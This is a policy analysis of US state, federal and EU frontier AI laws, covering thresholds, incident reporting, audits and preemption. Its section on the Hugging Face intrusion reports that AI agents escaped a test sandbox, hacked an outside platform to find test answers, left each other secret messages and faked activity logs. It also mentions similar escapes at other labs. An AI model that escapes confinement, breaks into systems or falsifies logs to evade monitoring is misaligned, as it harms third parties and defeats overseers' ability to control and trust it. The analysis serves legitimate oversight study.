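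A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing the disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its principal owners and a person who must handle official questions. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement without going to court. A full year of penalties would come to $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large developer's annual revenue.

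The filing could still help check which companies the act covers, because the office decides what information companies must include. Nothing in the act seems to prevent the office from asking each company for its compute calculation. The office can also require more information after an incident, and the companies fund its work through a shared charge. But the act does not explicitly let the office inspect a company's records, and a developer that thinks it is below the threshold would not file.

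### The harm thresholds

California and New York use the same definition of *catastrophic risk*, which Illinois follows closely. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
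- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

A *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report, is a separate category. Arnold and Llerena say all three states define it identically. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that California's definition was broader at that time.

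| Event | Reportable under the July 2025 bill | Reportable under the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights | Always | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | If harm results | If harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
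| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Unless it happens in a test designed to elicit this | The same exception, and the event must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Under the enacted law, if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt. This is hard to defend, because early reports are meant to let officials act before anyone is hurt.

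California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from either deciding that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose a developer has enough information for a reasonable belief on 3 March and confirms the incident on 10 March. Its New York report is due by 6 March. California's act does not define "discovering", so the report there is due by 18 March if the word means having enough information for a reasonable belief, or by 25 March if it means confirmation. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

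### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. Goyal and colleagues write that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, because SB 53 covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

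Their claim rests on the act and on an article by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The article quotes Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, who told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His office receives the reports, so its opinion matters, but only a court could settle the question. He also spoke on 10 August, and outside investigators published their findings later that month.

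The public facts rule out three of the four kinds of incident. The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The financial harm was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialized. The remaining clause, on deception, has several conditions.

Under this clause, a model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the agents had done this, because they might have been using every available means to complete their task, and public accounts did not show whether they had hidden anything. The later evidence is much stronger. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that a developer uses for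 monitoring comes very close to the plain meaning of the clause.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Goyal and colleagues leave out those last words. Similarly, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the public broadcaster KQED, reports that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a sealed environment, which is not obviously a test of whether agents will deceive their developer. OpenAI could answer that a hacking test with the safety filters switched off encourages every kind of evasion. This argument seems weak, because the company had confined the agents to stop them from doing what they did.

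The hardest condition to meet is that the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena observe that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and that this incident came nowhere near causing mass injury. However, the definition of catastrophic risk specifically lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. A state lawyer would still have to show that the event revealed a material increase in the risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The act does not specify a baseline for measuring that increase.

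Goyal and colleagues are therefore too definite. Under the state's own reading, OpenAI had no duty to report. That reading may well be right, but there is a reasonable argument against it, which the evidence of faked logs has strengthened. The developer is the first to resolve this kind of doubt. If the Attorney General disagreed, the state would have to prove the increase in risk largely from OpenAI's own files. Arnold and Llerena point out that this is circular, because officials want incident reports so that they can judge how serious an event was, but under this clause the developer must judge that before it has any duty to report.

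OpenAI would very probably have had to report the incident under the July 2025 bill. The bill's deception clause did not yet mention increased risk, and a loss of control that damaged property was enough by itself to require a report. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered the incident.

The state would not have learned much from a report, however. A report only has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI would not have had to say when it first noticed the problem, which is one of the main open questions about the case.

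SB 53 may still apply to the incident through OpenAI's framework, which has to describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI broke a commitment in that part of the framework, it violated the act whether or not it had to report the intrusion.

### How the audits disappeared

The July 2025 committee amendments to SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The amendments also required developers to disclose when a model passed one of their capability thresholds and what they did in response.

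By September the audits had gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists their removal among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same round of changes

- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- added the good-faith exception
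- made assessments of internal use confidential, where the earlier bill had required developers to publish them

Business groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill. Anthropic supported it.

Legislators considered whether outsiders could verify who was covered, but mostly left the question for later. Under the July bill, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation each year and was to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer could verify. The enacted law kept that aim but replaced the power to regulate with a power to make recommendations.

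Verification seems to have had little influence on the revenue figures. The committee's July summary explains the first threshold as a way to avoid burdening smaller startups, and its September summary presents the increase as a concession to opponents. Revenue is also easier to check than compute, but that advantage seems accidental. Neither summary considers whether losing the audits should change who the law covers, though the legislature had good reason to consider this after giving up its main way of checking compliance.

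New York's RAISE Act has a similar history and also lost its duty to bring in outside evaluators. As passed in June 2025, the bill would have barred developers from releasing models they determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". MultiState puts the threshold for that harm at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. According to MultiState, she negotiated a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. The compromise removed the release ban and changed the scope test from the cost of computing to the developer's revenue.

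Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Neither account mentions verification as a reason for the new scope test, but the disclosure statement and the office's rulemaking power make New York better able than California to check who is covered.

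### Enforcement up to December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and no penalty under it had become publicly known by December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was by then adding, or at least planning to add, staff and expertise for cases of this kind. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that he was building an AI accountability programme. His office was then investigating xAI over sexualised images from its Grok chatbot, not over catastrophic risk.

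Bonta has since opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico story, reports that he is monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. His binding agreement with OpenAI, from its 2025 restructuring, also requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A breach of that agreement might be easier to prove than a breach of SB 53.

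Other states have acted without a frontier AI law. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. Alabama had earlier joined a letter to the company from a coalition of 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. General investigative powers may therefore obtain more information from a developer than the incident reports SB 53 requires, at least once an event is public.

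In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, about a month after learning that its own models had carried out the attack (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

### Trust but verify

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues argue that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state should trust them to design their own safety practices and require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Rules written this way can adapt as the technology changes, and the disclosures give legislators better evidence for future laws. New York and Illinois have already built on the model.

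Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also notes that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, and that the act itself does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. The group accepts SB 53 as a first step for a state. It mainly objects to using the act as a federal standard, because Congress might take years to correct a mistake.

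Both sides can cite the 2025 report by Newsom's advisers, which first set out the approach but warned that transparency alone was insufficient and that independent verification was necessary. Singer and colleagues know the law unusually well, but they are not detached judges of it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 report and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

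The text of SB 53 favours the critics. California's agencies can receive, review and summarise documents and recommend changes, and the Attorney General can sue. None of them can use the act to enter a company, demand its logs or send in an auditor. The most serious known incident of the law's first year became public without any use of SB 53, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and OpenAI chose to publish its role.

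The act still exposes a company that breaks a clear promise to a lawsuit, and it gives an employee who knows about the breach somewhere to report it. Without the act, a developer could abandon its safety framework and would not have to explain the decision to the state. The act's value as a source of evidence is harder to judge until the Office of Emergency Services publishes its first anonymised summary of incidents, which it must produce each year from January 2027. The summary will contain very little if almost no events meet the definition of an incident.

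Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents and to strengthen the system for outside assessment. Arnold and Llerena propose a trigger that would be easier to apply. Developers would report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody was hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal advanced abilities or failed safeguards. They could send a short notice first and a fuller account after the emergency, and officials could investigate if the account left gaps.

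A rule like this would have required a notice about Hugging Face and put little burden on OpenAI. It would also be easier to enforce, because the state would have to prove only that the agents escaped, not how much more likely a catastrophe had become. The notice would still be OpenAI's own account of what happened, so California would need someone with access to the company's records to check it.

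## Mandatory independent audits in Illinois and elsewhere

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to open their records to an outside auditor once a year. The auditor will work for the developer, not the state, and will mostly check whether the developer follows the safety framework it wrote.

### What the auditor has to check

Section 10(d) of Illinois SB 315, signed into law as Public Act 104-0538, requires only large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes "large" on 1 January 2029, so its audit duty begins on 1 April 2029.

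The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, but the developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois's duty to have a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first reports may not appear until late that year or in 2029.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, and Section 10(d) does not require the auditor to be licensed, limit how many years an auditor may serve, or stop a developer from replacing one whose report it disliked.

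The audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents is in Section 15, so on a plain reading the auditor need not check whether the developer met it. The auditor can examine the developer's procedure for responding to incidents, because the framework has to describe it, but that is not the same as checking for unreported incidents. The omission may be an oversight, because Section 17 lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead only if that law's audits cover incident reporting.

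The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or tests on the model. An auditor could argue that some checks are impossible without them, but it would have to argue this with the developer, which is its client. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues are evidence against a general access right like this one, because different checks need different access.

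### What a clean report would certify

The auditor's main conclusion is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The act does not define the phrase. The report must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend ways to improve compliance.

Suppose one developer's framework promises 200 hours of expert testing for biological risk on every model, and the developer completes 200 hours on four models but only 180 on a fifth. Another developer promises "testing proportionate to the risk" and spends 20 hours on each model. The first developer's auditor may have to report a deviation, while the second developer could get a clean report after about a tenth of the testing.

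A clean report is therefore weak evidence that a company's capability thresholds or safeguards are sensible. Mandatory audits give developers another reason to write vague frameworks, because an outsider will now compare each specific promise with the records.

The audit is still useful when a developer's promises are specific. In California, a developer that claimed 200 hours and did 50 would probably be caught only if an employee reported it, whereas an Illinois auditor can ask for the time sheets. The auditor's report must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given senior staff real authority over compliance. An auditor can find that nobody has this authority even if the framework is vague.

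Trust in a clean report should also depend on how thoroughly the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues proposed their four assurance levels for this purpose in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the proposal is the founding framework of AVERI, an organisation that Brundage leads and that endorsed the Illinois bill.

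SB 315 does not specify an assurance level. Its access clause could support the second level but probably not the fourth, which is the only level at which auditors could rule out significant deception. An auditor who may see only "materials" depends on the company to reveal which materials exist. The report has to describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so an expert reader could estimate the level unless the developer redacted that part. Requiring auditors to state the level would be an easy improvement.

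### Who gets the full report, and what follows a bad one

The developer receives the auditor's report and publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both may ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too, and nothing in the audit provisions entitles the state to the full text.

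Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. A developer might volunteer one, or the Attorney General might get one through a lawsuit. The developer decides what to redact, under much the same rules as in California, and the act gives officials no procedure for challenging redactions they think go too far.

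The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so a court could expect the report to exist. But the act does not require the auditor to keep working papers, and the developer can forbid the auditor to keep copies of the company's records. Years later, a court might therefore have the auditor's conclusion without the documents it was based on.

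A bad audit report is not in itself a violation. Section 25 of the engrossed bill, which the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate vote, lists penalties for failing to have an audit and failing to comply with the safety framework, but not for failing to follow an auditor's recommendations. The House passed that text without amendment, according to LegiScan's history, so the penalties should be the same in the act. If an auditor reports that a company broke its framework, the Attorney General has a promising lead but must still prove the breach in court.

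A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, the same limit as for any other first violation, although anyone could see that the report was missing from its website.

The audit could also affect cases about false statements, where Illinois has the same good-faith exception as California. If an auditor tells a company in March that it skipped tests required by its framework, and the company announces in April that it follows the framework, the company could hardly claim good faith. But a clean report would support a claim of good faith even if the audit was superficial, so a weak audit could leave the state with a harder case than no audit.

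### Why Illinois kept the same scope threshold

Illinois added an audit requirement without changing the scope threshold that California and New York use. The record suggests that legislators carried over the existing threshold rather than choosing one with audits in mind.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3312, which the Illinois General Assembly lists as introduced in February 2026, already defined "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A House bill from Representative Daniel Didech, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, included third-party audits. In May the two became the lead sponsors of SB 315 in their chambers, and the act reads like a combination of their earlier bills. Legislators had little time to reconsider the definitions. According to LegiScan, Edly-Allen filed her first amendment on 11 May,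 the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later.

This history records the votes but doesn't explain them, so somebody may have considered another threshold and rejected it. But the Daily Herald reported that the law followed California's and New York's as part of a push for a state-led national framework, an aim that favours identical definitions. Utah's HB 286, which failed this year, used the same two figures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

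An audit costs more than publishing documents, which is a reason to raise the threshold and cover fewer companies. If a $500 million company and a $10 billion company each paid $5 million for an audit, the first would spend 1% of its revenue and the second 0.05%. But audits should also make the other duties more effective, so exempting a dangerous developer would lose more of their benefit, which is a reason to cover more companies. Which effect is larger depends on how good the audits are, and nobody will know that before 2029. Illinois could have avoided the choice by setting a separate threshold for audits.

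Keeping the threshold may, intentionally or not, make Illinois's audits useful to California and New York as well. A large developer in Illinois is usually also a large developer in those states, and will probably use one safety framework for all three. The audit report will be public, so the attorneys general of California and New York can also see any finding that the company broke its framework.

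### Two kinds of outside check in the FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sets a separate threshold for its most demanding check. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a *very large* one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers need a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones also need continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization", a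 private body with a federal licence.

The table compares four invented developers, all above 10^26 operations.

| Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $2 billion | No audit | Yearly audit |
| $600 million | $800 million | Yearly audit | No audit |
| $4 billion | $15 billion | Yearly audit | Yearly audit and licensed verifier |
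| None | $5 billion | No audit | No audit |

The spending test includes developers that invest heavily before they sell much, but a research company with no product would still not be covered. The bill counts spending on training, security and evaluation regardless of how the company accounts for it, which removes some of the difficulty with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their spending. It also requires the totals to be recalculated every month, so a fast-growing developer could be covered before the next calendar year.

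Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the agency would need a new act of Congress to cover that developer.

The sponsors seem to have adjusted their thresholds as the checks changed. Their June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required licensed auditors to check compliance every six months at every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July they required licensed verifiers only for much larger companies and gave those verifiers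 a harder question.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer substantially comply with Section 10? | Did it substantially comply with its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access named in the text | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
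| Official entitled to the full report | None | Probably the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary, at the same time as the developer |

("Probably" is in the table because the bill's audit clause promises officials a redacted report, while its general clause on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary the full text.)

The federal compliance audit provision copies much of Illinois's wording, but passing the audit would show more because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. A developer could not pass with a framework that promised almost nothing.

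The licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough under the bill's test, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful because tests go out of date quickly, but it leaves the verifier with a very difficult estimate. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes, but at 1 in 100 the expected loss is $10 billion and it fails. With current evidence, competent verifiers could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of 100.

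Several of the bill's rules would make a verifier harder to mislead or pressure. The verifier would have to report any limits on its access. The Under Secretary would get the final report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not respond to it privately first. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident, and both the verifier and the developer would have to keep the supporting materials for five years.

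The bill would protect the verifier from nearly all lawsuits, because an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Unlike an ordinary auditor, the verifier's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence, for instance if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards and it had not warned of the problem.

A very large developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it was responding to the recommendations, but the penalties do not cover a developer that answers on time and then does too little. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or release.

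Fines would be much larger than in Illinois because each day of a violation counts separately, at up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, a developer saved $2 million by ignoring one duty. If it ignored that duty for 30 days and the government had a 10% chance of proving the breach, the expected fine would be up to $3 million, more than it saved. In Illinois, the expected fine for a first violation would be $100,000.

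### Who controls what evaluators publish

These laws do not yet require outside audits, so for now outsiders get access to frontier companies on terms the companies agree to. In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. But as Reuters reported in October, the accord does not specify how to conduct these evaluations.

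Anthropic and OpenAI had already made voluntary promises about outside evaluation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. These statements concerned *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a company instead of receiving access for a single test. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not decided what Faculty could see or how it would report.

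According to Reuters, the companies offered less in negotiations than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication out of concern for trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The companies were also discussing whether their own employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

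Both companies disputed parts of this account:

- Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them.
- OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

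Anthropic's answer is a significant concession, because a right to approve a report includes the right to refuse. A new firm would also have reason to please the company until it had earned the freer terms. OpenAI's stated position is better, but how much better depends on what counts as confidential. A person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

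Similar terms existed before the dispute. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators who independently tested GPT-5 after its release could publish without OpenAI's approval, but those with early access had signed confidentiality agreements and needed approval. Evaluators therefore had more freedom to publish after release, when their findings could no longer affect the decision to release the model.

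More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. SB 315 would partly meet these demands for auditors by specifying what their reports must contain and requiring the developer to publish them, so a company could not suppress a bad report by withholding approval. But the developer would make the redactions, and the auditor would have no right under the act to publish anything itself.

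### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows what voluntary access can achieve. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine what its agents had done. Reuters reports that the two nonprofits planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and asked about them, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

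OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also disclosed that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

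That admission is a stronger argument for mandatory audits than any misconduct by OpenAI. The company cooperated and the investigators were candid, but their need to be invited back affected the report. A legal duty to give auditors access would relieve some of that pressure, but auditors would still want to be rehired the next year.

Compulsory audits would not replace investigations like this one. Illinois requires an annual audit but cannot order one after an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could do so for very large developers. The subject matter differs too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence on whether their internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and whether training might be hiding worse misbehaviour. An Illinois auditor would have to consider these questions only as far as the developer's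 framework covered them.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress could *preempt* the Illinois audit requirement before audits begin, which would stop the state from enforcing it. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting the state frontier AI acts, and all of them still stood.

The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states in other ways. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national standard under which states could not regulate AI development. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some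 state AI laws as already preempted. The privacy group EPIC says neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law before any court ruled on a challenge involving the Justice Department, so that case did not settle the question.

Political pressure has been more effective than legal arguments against state AI legislation. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that HB 286 was "unfixable", and the bill failed in Utah's legislature after passing a House committee without dissent.

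The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have ended the Illinois audit by stopping states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' intention was clear, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. A lawyer might still argue that "new" spares laws already in force. Without the Illinois audit, some developers, such as the one in the table with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending, would have had no audit at all.

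Trahan has since changed course, releasing a summary on 19 November of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte and that the new version adds audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the bill's chances from January, but it would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress and would still need the president's signature or a veto override.

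The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Schruers's objection is weaker against frontier AI laws than against most AI rules, because the audits apply only to very large companies and the three states have nearly the same definitions.

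A floor would also require somebody to decide which law is more protective, which is not obvious for audits. Illinois would cover some companies that the July version of the federal bill leaves out, but the federal verifiers would have to answer a harder question and would report to an official who could act on the answer. Section 17 of SB 315 already offers a way to avoid duplication. The Illinois agency can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter audits, and a developer that complies with that law also satisfies the Illinois act. The one-page White House accord would hardly qualify, because it contains no audit rules to compare.

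## Inspection by the regulator in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand records from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, test the model, and fine the company. It can do this without waiting for the company to accept that the law covers it. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work.

### What the 10^25 line does

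The AI Act applies its strictest duties to models with *systemic risk*. This is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before a model exists, so Article 51 creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

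Under Article 52, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due months before training ends.

The provider may contest the classification in the same notice, but it must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider's small size is not a valid argument. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat evidence about capabilities, including forecasts of test scores, as especially relevant. The Commission must reject arguments that are too weak, so the provider, which has the evidence, bears the burden of proof.

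For a model below the line, the Commission has to make the case. It can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
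- test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the number of business and individual users

These criteria cover much of what training compute misses, but the annex does not say how much weight each one has.

### One model on each side of the line

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, plan to release models in autumn 2027. On 1 March, Alder approves a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations and Birch approves one of 9 × 10^24.

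| | Alder (above the line) | Birch (below the line) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice based on compute | Due by 15 March | None |
| Who has to persuade whom | Alder must persuade the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk | The Commission must show that the model is equivalent to one with high-impact capabilities |
| Duties at release | Documentation and copyright, plus model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Documentation and copyright |
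| Way out of the stricter duties | A successful rebuttal | If designated, a request for reassessment after at least six months, with new reasons |

Alder has no finished model to test, so its rebuttal would have to rely on forecasts. It might use smaller versions to predict a score of 55% on a set of hard tests where the leading models score 90%. That would be decent evidence that its model will trail them. But by 2027 almost any model of this size may trail the leaders, so Alder's case would be hard to call exceptional. The rebuttal would be stronger if it also cited something specific to Alder's model, such as training data that contains no biology or computer code. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not suspend Alder's duties in the meantime.

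Birch discovers after release that its model nearly matches the leaders when given enough time to reason. By then, 14,000 European businesses have registered to use it. Under Annex XIII, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market, although this is only one of the criteria for designation. The panel notices the test scores and alerts the AI Office, which asks Birch for its evaluations. The Commission then designates the model. Birch now has the same duties as Alder, but the model may already have been on sale for half a year.

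Read literally, Article 52 would have required Birch to notify the Commission if the model matched the leading models, because the compute presumption is only one way to meet the condition. But Birch could easily dispute whether and when the model matched them, because there would be no number to compare.

The act also makes it easier to check whether a model is above the threshold. Providers must record the compute used in training in their technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The three US state acts have no such rule. However, the EU exempts providers of open-source models from this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. If Birch released its model as open source, it would have no duty to keep the record that could show whether the model was below the threshold. The Commission could still ask for the information, but Birch might not have kept it.

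### The Commission's powers, in order

The act sets out a sequence of powers that become steadily more intrusive:

1. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give facts and reasons, and the Commission decides whether to act on it.
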